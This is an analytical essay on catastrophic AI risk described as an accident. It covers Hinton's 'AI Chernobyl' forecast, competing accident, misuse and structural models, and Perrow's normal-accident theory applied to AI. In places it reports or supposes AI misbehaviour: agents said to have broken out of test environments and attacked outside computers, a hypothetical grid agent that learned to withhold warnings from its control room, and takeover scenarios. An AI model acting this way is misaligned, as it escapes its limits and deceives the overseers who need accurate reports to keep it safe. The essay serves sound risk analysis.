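# Catastrophic AI Risk Described as an Accident, and the Question of Mechanism

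## What an accident-style claim says and what it leaves out

An accident-style claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that AI will cause sudden, large and unintended harm, made by comparing it to an industrial or everyday accident, such as a reactor explosion, a plane crash or a car without brakes. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made a widely reported one in an interview that The Guardian published on 3 November 2026. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he said, as quoted in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI* (Landymore, 2026).

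Hinton meant the comparison to a nuclear accident to convey scale, Khaama Press reported, not to predict one. His two examples were an AI-powered attack on the electricity supply that causes a "massive brownout" (a drop in voltage across a grid, short of a complete loss of power) and a failure that shuts down the financial system for a week. He added that people could recover from such an event and that it would make world leaders, except Trump, take notice. He gave a deadline, a rough scale, two systems that might fail and a forecast of recovery, which is much more than most public warnings contain.

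News outlets then filled in the rest differently. The Hungarian site 444, in *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), reported a worldwide power cut or a hack that brings down global payments. Khaama Press also kept the two examples separate, but Landymore joined them, so that the brownout takes down the financial system. These versions describe different disasters. If the power failure brings down the financial system, one successful attack is enough to cause both, whereas separate examples each require an attack on a different industry with its own defences.

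It is also unclear who would carry out the attack. Landymore's paraphrase covers both AI systems acting on their own and AI systems directed by "nefarious actors". Hinton had in mind the events of the previous summer, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of their test environments and attacked outside computers. According to 444, he compared those events with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They suggest that he meant AI acting alone. But Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* recalled an earlier podcast appearance in which he attributed "all of the short-term risks" to people who misuse AI, and a disaster before the end of 2027 is surely a short-term risk. If people direct the attack, the disaster is sabotage and belongs to the misuse model, in which catastrophe comes from people who use AI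 to do harm on purpose. The word "Chernobyl" then describes the size of the damage but not its cause.

### What counts as an accident

Machine-learning researchers had given "accident" a technical sense ten years earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from the poor design of AI systems used in the real world. Its introduction narrows the causes to a wrong objective function (the formal statement of what the system should maximise), carelessness about the learning process, and other implementation errors. It then describes an accident more loosely as a case where a designer has some task in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results.

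Amodei and colleagues illustrated the idea of an accident with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. It covers a mess with something it cannot see through, because its reward depends on seeing no mess. While learning to mop, it tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet. They sorted such failures by where the design went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or know the right one but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, the system may learn badly because its data is poor or its model is too simple. Each of these explains how a well-meaning designer can end up with a harmful machine.

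None of them explains how accidents could grow from a broken vase to a broken power grid, and Amodei and colleagues did not set out to explain this. They thought that talk of superintelligent agents with badly specified goals tends to become imprecise speculation, and that researchers could discuss accidents well without invoking such agents. They did observe that more autonomous systems, such as machines that control industrial processes, can do harm that people may be unable to correct. That is a reason to expect larger accidents, but they did not say how large.

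Their definition sets no minimum level of harm and depends on what the designer intended, so it includes misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) kept the 2016 definition and examined three of the original problems using real-world cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) used a narrower definition that separated accidents from both misuse and misalignment, reasoning that a misaligned system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. Its example of an accident is the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft because of a single missing hyphen. If an agent breaks out of a test environment knowing that its developers forbid this, that is an accident under the 2016 definition but not under the 2025 one.

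Public speakers mostly use "accident" in a wide sense. Paul Christiano, one of the six people who wrote the 2016 paper and now a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in November 2026 that an AI-related accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). He was talking about a takeover, in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth instead of humans. A takeover is very different from a missing hyphen, but it fits the 2016 definition. In the wide sense, which is the right one for weighing warnings like his and Hinton's, an accident is harm that neither the developers nor the users of a system intended, whether a typing error or misalignment caused it.

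### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Hinton's brownout and Christiano's takeover also differ enough in size to be different kinds of event. A catastrophe harms a whole society, or several at once, through mass death or the failure of services people depend on, but people may recover from it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential catastrophes into extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future.

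The last of these need not involve a disaster. People could hand over one decision after another until they had no realistic way of taking them back. This is closer to the structural model, in which catastrophe comes from incentives, competition and institutions, than to an accident like Chernobyl.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that anyone who predicts human extinction must show that something terrible would happen and also why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. This seems right, because people live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some of them could adapt even to an unprecedented global disaster. The requirement applies fully to accident-style claims, because the accidents that speakers choose for comparison are ones that humanity survived.

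### A mechanism, shown on a kitchen fire

A causal mechanism is the sequence of steps that leads from a first event to a loss of a stated size, along with the reason each step follows from the one before. Most people can reconstruct the mechanism of a kitchen fire, for example.

A cook puts a pan of oil on a high flame and goes to answer the front door. This is the initiating event, the first departure from the intended use of the stove. The oil gets hot enough to catch fire. Several barriers could still stop the accident: a smoke alarm, a lid within reach, or the cook coming back after a minute. But the alarm has no battery, and the cook stays at the door talking. The flames spread to a greasy extractor hood and then to the wall cupboards, hot gas collects under the ceiling, and soon the whole room is burning. This is the escalation, in which a local failure becomes a large one. The loss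 is the kitchen, and perhaps also the rest of the house or the life of someone asleep upstairs.

Anyone who doubts this story knows what to check. They can ask whether a domestic stove gets hot enough to set oil on fire, whether the alarm works, which they can test by pressing a button, and whether the cupboards are made of something that burns. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

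The steps also determine the size of the loss. The same forgotten pan ruins only itself if the lid goes on in time, burns one kitchen if a fire door holds, and burns a whole street if the houses are timber and stand wall to wall. The loss depends on the barriers and on what the flames can reach, so proving that cooks forget pans shows very little about whether a street will burn.

Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same requirement to AI risk. They argue that an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of a barrier and the loss of any chance to recover each need an explanation, and that evidence for one does not automatically count as evidence for the others.

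### Three degrees of specification

Warnings about AI differ in how much of such a chain they contain. The least specific give an outcome without the steps that lead to it. For example, in December 2024 Hinton put the risk that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure that La Nouvelle Tribune repeats. He was hardly more specific in a November 2026 interview with Channel 4 News, when he spoke of "many ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to", as Kennedy (2026) reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Dir.bg's *"Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*, a Bulgarian account of the interview, adds that he mentioned new viruses and the control systems of nuclear weapons. These instruments belong somewhere in a chain, but he did not explain how an AI system would get hold of them or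 why nobody would stop it.

At other times, speakers name an outcome and compare it to a known accident. A listener who remembers Chernobyl understands that the speaker means something sudden, destructive and hard to ignore. But the listener may also assume a mechanism that nobody has described. A reactor contains enough energy and radioactive material to do great damage once control of it fails. Someone who compares an AI system to a reactor should explain what would make losing control of the system similarly damaging. It might be access to the power grid, or thousands of copies that all fail in the same way.

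The most specific warnings set out a chain of steps that other people can check one at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki offer a template for such a chain: a hazardous process that involves AI has effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, preservation and recovery fail, and the outcome is existential. They call the sequence illustrative and attach no probability to it, which is appropriate because the template doesn't specify how each step would happen. It is useful because it shows how many steps a specific warning would need to explain.

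Hinton's statement of 3 November gives a well-specified outcome and a comparison. He named the loss, the deadline and a type of initiating event, an attack. He left out the barriers and the escalation. He did not explain how the attacker, human or artificial, would get from an ordinary internet connection into the network that controls a grid, why the operator's engineers would not cut off the affected part, or why the trouble would spread to neighbouring regions and last.

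### What the missing steps cost

Hinton's forecast has a deadline, so in principle anyone can test it by waiting. According to the Romanian report *Catastrofă provocată de inteligența artificială. „Nașul AI” avertizează*, he gave Channel 4 a shorter deadline of between six months and a year. But he set no threshold for what would count as his Chernobyl. If criminals used an AI model to help them break into a power company, and one region lost supply for two days, people on both sides of the argument could say the result supported them. Waiting is also a poor way to test a warning, because the warning is no longer useful by the time the result is known. If a forecast states the steps that lead to the disaster, people can check them earlier. For example, engineers can find out this year whether an AI agent can get into a replica of a grid operator's network, and either answer would bear on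 the forecast.

Leaving out the mechanism also makes prevention harder to plan. Tom's Guide reported that Hinton wants an authority modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, to which companies would have to give good statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. He may well be right that such an authority should exist, but his forecast does not settle what it should test. If the danger is an agent that attacks the grid unprompted, the trials must examine how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything. If the danger is a saboteur with a good AI assistant, the trials must measure how much the model helps malicious users, and checks on customers might achieve more than any trial. If grids would fail mainly because power companies defend them badly, regulating AI models would not address the main problem.

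Hinton says people would recover from the event he expects. If it happened exactly as he describes, it would show that AI can help bring about a catastrophe, but leave open whether AI could cause an existential one. Yet the press presents the two together. The headline of Kennedy's article is about a coming Chernobyl, while the text reports that Hinton sees a "significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. A reader could easily think that an argument for the first risk also supports the second, or the reverse.

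A claim without a mechanism may still be true. An insurer can predict roughly how many kitchens in a city will burn next year without being able to describe any of the fires in advance. The insurer relies on a record of thousands of earlier fires, but no comparable record of AI catastrophes exists, so confidence in an accident-style claim has to come from somewhere else. Possible sources are theories of how accidents arise, comparisons with past disasters, philosophical arguments, causal chains that researchers have written out, experiments on how AI models fail, reports of the incidents of 2026, and the judgement of experts and forecasters. For each source, it matters which steps of a causal chain it supports and how large a loss those steps could produce.

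## Accident, misuse and structure as rival models

Hinton's blackout could come from AI systems acting on their own or from people directing them. Writers on AI policy used to call these accident and misuse, and treated them as the only two possibilities. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both labels cover only the last step before the harm, either the system that misbehaved or the person who gave the order. The causes usually start much earlier, and so do the chances to intervene.

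Their first illustration is the European railways in 1914. The powers moved their armies by rail, on timetables that interlocked so closely that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start and widen a war that governments entered largely out of fear. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But even if they mattered a great deal, neither "accident" nor "misuse" would describe their role, because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

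To decide whether a harm needs a structural explanation, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining that one person had behaved differently. Perhaps an engineer was more careful, or a criminal never got access to the system. If the danger would then have been much smaller, it makes sense to focus on that person. If it would have been about the same, because someone else would soon have done the same thing, it makes more sense to look at the incentives everyone faced. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

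The same question can change how people understand an accident that looks simple. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. A structural explanation uses these pressures to explain why the engineers disabled the brake.

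AI can also increase risk by changing the conditions in which states make decisions. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missiles, the other might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Even if the war that followed involved no AI systems, AI would have made it more likely.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that engineers and ethicists should work with historians and social scientists, who study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them. They also wanted governments to agree on norms and institutions, as with the Montreal Protocol, because no single company or country can change everyone's incentives.

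### Why structure is not a third kind of risk

Structural risks are hard to treat as a third kind beside accidents and misuse, because accidents and misuse can themselves have structural causes. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author explained this in a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. If structure is a way of looking at risks, it makes little sense to ask what share of them is structural. A better question is how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed, compared with how much other measures would reduce it.

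A commenter complained that even this post was too willing to call the Uber crash an accident, because the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. One co-author largely agreed. By then, the co-author thought that sorting risks into categories mostly caused confusion, and that people should simply remember that malice, incompetence and incentives can all contribute to a disaster, often together.

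This mixing makes incidents hard to count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that many of more than 1,600 documented AI risks do not fit neatly into one category. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 AI incidents, avoids part of the difficulty by coding each one on two separate questions. The first is whether the harm came from misuse or from the use the provider intended. The second is where the harm first arose, whether in the system's own behaviour, in people's dealings with the system, or in something wider, such as a market. The Uber crash would presumably count as a failure of the system in its intended use. Neither answer would include the disabled brake, so a tally of the answers cannot show how often incentives contributed to an accident.

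### Whether the word "accident" excuses anyone

People who worry about AI have also argued over the word "accident". In 2017 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum urged them to talk about "AI accidents". The term makes it clear to newcomers that a disaster does not require malice. It also puts a biased algorithm and a runaway superintelligence on one scale, so people who doubt the second can still support work on the first.

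*Proposal*, a post on another forum, recommended the word "accident" for unaligned AI and compared the danger to that of operating heavy machinery. The comparison is sensible in that society does not let a factory run dangerous machines merely because their designer means well or has a brilliant safety plan, but expects the factory to use risk management too. One commenter liked the idea but saw why others might not, since "accident" suggests a departure from a safe normal course, whereas with advanced AI the harmful course may be the normal one.

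In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), David Krueger (2023) objects to both terms. He argues that a known side effect is not an accident, and that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and deployed the technology, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He thinks "misuse" is no better because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects something in between, in which fairly selfish people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

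He also claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. He recommended the post by Whittlestone and her co-author as a primer, although they explain in it why such proportions make little sense.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" is the word that sounds like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful, when the incentives push developers to be less careful.

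Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that President Carter's commission on "the accident at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame. He also needed a short name for a catastrophe that nobody wanted. When he tells newcomers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual work, might kill everyone, they assume that somebody will have wanted it to, however often he corrects them. Rob Bensinger thought the real weakness of "accident" was that it sounds minor, but he preferred it to "recklessness" because researchers who do not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was about someone else.

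Shah and Byrnes seem right that "accident" means unintended harm, whether or not somebody was negligent. Krueger is right that many listeners still hear the word as an excuse. Another participant, Olivier Coutu, reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning it for this reason.

Krueger is also right that the two labels leave something out. Byrnes himself gave a good example, in which two countries at war each order an AGI to win, both systems obey, and the crossfire kills everyone. Both systems behaved as their designers wanted, and neither army has to be a villain. Byrnes agreed that "accident or misuse" is a poor way to divide up existential risk, and Krueger added a note to his post saying that he objected mainly to using the two words as a pair, not to either word. The two were closer than the post's title suggests, and their remaining disagreement was largely about connotation.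 Resolving it would not settle, for example, whether the companies behind the incidents of 2026 were negligent.

### DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah later led a large team at Google DeepMind, which included Dafoe, in writing a plan for making AGI safe. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks by the kind of defence they call for, which depends largely on who, if anyone, has bad intent. They describe four areas:

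- Misuse: a user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent that runs a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented it.

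*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* counts both misalignment and mistakes as accidents. Shah and colleagues separate the two by what the system knew, and they use "know" very broadly. A system knows the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies in the system itself or in its training. A program that rejects loan applicants because of a bias against minorities is therefore misaligned, even though it has no plan to cause harm. An assistant that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

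The distinction matters because Shah and colleagues think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. When there is no adversary, they argue, ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work about as well on an AI system's mistakes as on human ones. Such engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because they set a very high bar for "severe". They therefore leave mistakes out of their plan. They also leave out structural risks, because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions that a developer can't supply.

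If they are right about mistakes, the AI failures that most resemble everyday accidents are among the least likely to become catastrophes. A burnt-out transmission line or the missing hyphen that destroyed Mariner 1 would be a poor guide to the danger. Misalignment would be a better basis for predicting an AI Chernobyl, because a misaligned system may work against the people trying to stop it.

But the argument assumes that companies will use the safety engineering they have. Uber's engineers had a safeguard that could have prevented the crash, and they switched it off. Perrow's theory of normal accidents is another reason for doubt. It holds that small failures in complex systems interact in ways nobody foresaw and so nobody tested.

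Choosing the wrong area could also lead to the wrong defence, or even a harmful one. An AI system that reliably does what people ask is more useful to everyone, including criminals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they see no reason in principle why alignment must do so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that regulators can hope to use insurance to reduce accidents but not intentional attacks, because nobody can buy cover for harm they cause on purpose.

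### Catastrophe without a sudden beginning

Hinton's blackout happens on a particular day. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that most discussion of existential risk from AI likewise describes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent system. She calls this the decisive hypothesis. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

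Her illustration is set in 2040, when fake media have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Because nobody trusts what they read, governments can't restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

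This story contains a blackout much like Hinton's. Hinton expects people to recover from his, but Kasirzadeh argues that their ability to recover depends on what has happened to their society beforehand, which an account of the attack alone would leave out. The point is a good one, but her story does not demonstrate it very well. She hypothesizes that a modest shock could be enough to cause collapse once society is fragile, yet a coordinated attack on three continents would be a catastrophe in any society. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the years of decline. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and calls for simulations to refine the hypothesis.

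In Kasirzadeh's account, a slow build-up still ends in a fast collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that needs no triggering event. The paper, which Krueger co-wrote, works out in detail the kind of structural risk he had in mind. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work.

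In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. If AI does most of the work, workers lose most of that income, and what they want has less influence on what companies produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that do not. People might try to protect themselves through politics, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics too.

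Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder result, in which people remain prosperous but decide less and less, and a severe one, in which people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Neither result requires an AI system to seize power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the severe version as a flowchart that starts with AI capability and leads to widespread use, then lost jobs, then people who cannot meet basic needs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds a stage, arguing that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous agents.

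Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out resistance. They describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so the societies in their scenarios slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people have tended to fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have gone on strike for rules about AI.

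This criticism has merit, though Jedlička somewhat overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they answer that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. They give little evidence that this pressure would be strong enough to defeat organised opposition. On the other hand, the loom-breakers did not stop the looms, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived, so evidence that people will resist isn't enough to show that they will succeed.

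### One power failure, told four ways

To compare these models, suppose the company running a regional power grid lets an AI agent decide how much current each transmission line carries. On a hot evening, one line overheats and fails. Its current shifts to the neighbouring lines, which overload and disconnect, and two million people lose electricity for a day and a half.

It may have been a mistake. A maintenance crew had recorded that the line was worn, but in a database that the agent could not read. The agent sent a current that a sound line would have carried safely.

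The cause may have been misalignment. During training, the company had rewarded the agent for keeping costs and alarms low, and the agent had learned to withhold temperature warnings. It had the reading that evening and did not send it to the control room.

It may have been misuse. A contractor the company had dismissed still had a working password and instructed the agent to overload the line.

Or the explanation may be structural. Other grid companies had cut their spare capacity and night staff after they introduced agents, and this one did the same to keep its prices competitive. The agent worked as intended and everyone followed the rules. If the line had survived that evening, another would probably have failed in the next heatwave.

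| Model | Cause | Evidence needed | Remedy implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident (mistake) | The agent lacked a maintenance record | Logs of the data it received, and a simulation with the record added | Testing, gradual introduction, automatic checks on the agent's commands |
| Accident (misalignment) | The agent had learned to hold back warnings | Signs that it had the reading and withheld it, and the same behaviour in trials | Better training and oversight, and monitoring of the agent as a possible saboteur |
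| Misuse | The contractor ordered the overload | Access logs, the instruction itself and a motive | Tighter access, refusal of harmful instructions, prosecution |
| Structural | Competition had removed spare capacity and staff | A comparison with grids under less pressure | Rules on reserves and staffing that bind every company |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The contractor's order might have failed if anyone had been on duty that night, and a company under less pressure might have cancelled his password. An investigator who stops at the first true explanation will probably recommend only one of the remedies.

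The structural remedy may be the hardest to adopt, because it needs action from people who profit from the present arrangement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, similarly argues that without outside constraints, the actors those experts held most responsible for dealing with AI risks in general have structural reasons not to act.

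In all four versions, the failure spreads from one line to two million people in the same way. How far it spreads depends on how much the neighbouring lines can carry and when they disconnect. We can't work out either from knowing whether the agent was mistaken, misaligned or misused. The structural version does explain why there was so little spare capacity, but none of the four explains how a regional outage could become a national catastrophe, let alone an existential one.

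Kulveit and colleagues would have less reason to worry about the outage than about its aftermath. If the company's engineers could no longer run the grid without the agent, they would have to switch the agent back on, whatever the investigators found.

### How much of a mechanism each model supplies

Like the accident model, other models of catastrophic AI risk have missing steps. Sienicki and Sienicki list factors that might matter for misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition, and write the risk from each as a function of its factors. They do not specify the functions, and they say that their expressions identify things to investigate and are not complete causal models. They also combine the four into one overall function, because competition can weaken safeguards and misuse can involve autonomous systems.

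The accident model is most informative about the initiating event, which it can trace to the kinds of design error that Amodei and colleagues classified. It is less informative about why the barriers against catastrophe would fail. If the system has merely made a mistake, every barrier must fail through bad luck or neglect. A misaligned and sufficiently capable system may get around the barriers itself, but anyone who proposes this has to show that it could and would.

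The misuse model has an advantage here because attackers deliberately try to defeat barriers. It is also easier to test in advance. Shah and colleagues want developers to identify which attackers might cause severe harm, what they would do and which AI capabilities they would need, and then to check whether a model has those capabilities. They also suggest that the harm could grow because one person, who can already use a car as a weapon, might in future use a whole fleet. Many warnings about misuse include none of this detail. "Terrorists could use AI to make a virus" leaves out who would do the laboratory work and why doctors would fail to contain the outbreak, so it is no more specific than a warning of an "AI Chernobyl".

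Structural accounts are good at explaining why barriers are missing. Their proponents often deliberately leave the initiating event open, because when conditions are dangerous enough, almost any event will set off a catastrophe. Some accounts are fairly complete. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, for example, describe how better tracking of submarines could lead to a nuclear first strike, although they say that the plausibility of this scenario remains to be seen.

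This kind of explanation is too easy to give, because most companies face competition and someone can blame competitive pressure for almost any disaster. To support the claim, an investigator has to show that such disasters are rarer where the pressure is weaker, or trace the pressure to a particular decision. The account of the Uber crash is persuasive because it traces the pressure to the engineers' decision to switch off the brake and identifies what they were afraid of.

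## What theories of accidents predict about AI

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some kinds of systems, however careful the designers and operators are. If some AI systems are among them, it may be reasonable to predict an AI accident without knowing how it will happen.

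### Perrow's two properties

Perrow was interested in accidents that start with small failures, none of which would matter much alone. He thought two properties of a system allow such failures to combine and spread.

One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or quickly understand. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one. A fault in one stage can then show up as a strange temperature in another. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault holds up the next station and everyone can see why.

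The other property is tight coupling, which means there is no slack between parts, so a change in one immediately changes the other. A nuclear reactor is tightly coupled because its operators can't delay removing the heat it produces. In a university, which is loosely coupled, a department can postpone a lecture when the lecturer falls ill, and the chemistry laboratory is unaffected.

In a normal accident, a few minor faults occur close together and interact. The operators see readings that make no sense to them, because neither the designers nor the training manual foresaw this combination. They form a wrong idea of what is happening and act on it, and the trouble reaches other parts before anyone discovers the mistake. In a linear system they would probably have understood the problem, and in a loosely coupled one they would have had time to think. Perrow therefore expected normal accidents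 where a system has both properties, and he placed industries on a grid:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, military expeditions |

If a dam cracks, engineers may be unable to save it, but they know what is happening. Perrow attributes such an accident to a failed component, not to the system. Power grids, which Hinton expects AI to attack, are also relatively linear, so Perrow's theory does not predict that they are especially prone to normal accidents. But a company that let AI agents run its power lines might make its grid more complex.

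Perrow calls an accident "normal" when the danger is built into the system, not because such accidents are frequent. *Book Review*, a summary of his book, illustrates this with the line "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Perrow also thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse, since every alarm or backup is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which confused the operators (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*). Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Each rocket joint on the space shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal as a backup, which helped persuade managers that a launch in cold weather would be safe. But the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*,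 expects similar trouble with AI. A program that monitors a model may fail without anyone noticing, and its presence may make the operators less watchful.

Perrow thinks reorganising the staff does not solve the problem either. Central control makes an organisation simpler but couples its parts more tightly, while letting local staff decide loosens the coupling but adds complexity.

### Organisations with good records

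Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin asked instead why some organisations run dangerous technology for years with hardly any accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear plants and power grids, and concluded that good habits could prevent the accidents Perrow thought inevitable. People in these high-reliability organisations keep looking for new ways things could go wrong, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations and make sure a few colleagues always know what is happening across the whole operation. They practise responding to surprises and let whoever knows most about a problem deal with it, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

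Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applies these habits to AI. He wants systems that monitor their own behaviour for anomalies and combine several different models, so that an error in any one matters less. He also argues that nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but they also had 2,451 false alarms, about 91 per cent of all alarms. Officers could cope with this if they had time to check each alarm, which an officer with a body camera facing an armed suspect would not have.

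Dietterich's boldest proposal is that AI systems monitor the human team for complacency and overconfidence, and have the power to halt operations. Perrow would presumably have replied that such a monitor is another complicated part that can fail.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that most organisations could copy the ones in these studies. The researchers had picked organisations with good safety records, but that does not prove that the organisations' habits produced those records. The organisations also had unusual advantages. Their staff knew almost everything about the technology, which changed slowly. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's commanders can cancel flying in bad weather with little disruption. A junior sailor can order a pilot to abort a landing without knowing much else, because aborting at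 sea is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may come too close to a plane taking off from another runway.

AI companies lack most of these advantages. They don't fully understand their models, they replace them often, and they lose customers if they wait. If only high-reliability organisations should use AI in dangerous settings, as Dietterich recommends, few may qualify.

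### Safety as a matter of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from the difference between reliability and safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although all its components were reliable in this sense. Its legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew they would. The software interpreted the signal as a touchdown, as specified, and switched off the engines. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

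Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of controlling the whole system, including the managers and regulators as well as the machinery. Designers should state the constraints that the system must never violate, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and make sure that something enforces each one. Every controller, human or automatic, relies on a model of what it controls, and many accidents happen because the model no longer matches the facts. This happened to the power-grid agent, which overloaded a worn line because it could not read the maintenance record. Leveson would ask why nobody had made sure that the agent received such records, and why nothing else limited the current.

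Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven lessons for AI from this tradition. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of classifier performance, argues that many approaches to AI confuse making a system safer with making it work better. The Mars Polar Lander shows why this is a mistake, since software that followed the specification even more faithfully would still have switched off the engines.

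Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow because engineers can usually choose how complex and tightly coupled to make a design. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another. But designs that are made safer in this way are often less efficient.

### A chatbot, a trading agent and a thousand coding agents

Maas argues that many AI systems have both of Perrow's properties. Neural networks are so opaque that people cannot anticipate everything they will do, and often act too fast for anyone to intervene. He thinks many of these systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power. But he makes an exception when a slow human institution acts on the output, as when a court uses an algorithm to help with sentencing, so a system's place on the grid depends on how people use it.

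A chatbot that answers one person's questions is loosely coupled, because the user can check or ignore its answers and a bad answer to one user does not alter the answers to others. Its complexity is harder to judge. The model is opaque, but Perrow was concerned with unforeseen interactions between the parts of a system, and a model without tools has little to interact with. The chatbot belongs in the lower half of the grid, perhaps near universities. It could still do great harm by giving a million people the same bad medical advice, but this would not be a normal accident, because the harm would come from a single repeated fault rather than from interactions between faults.

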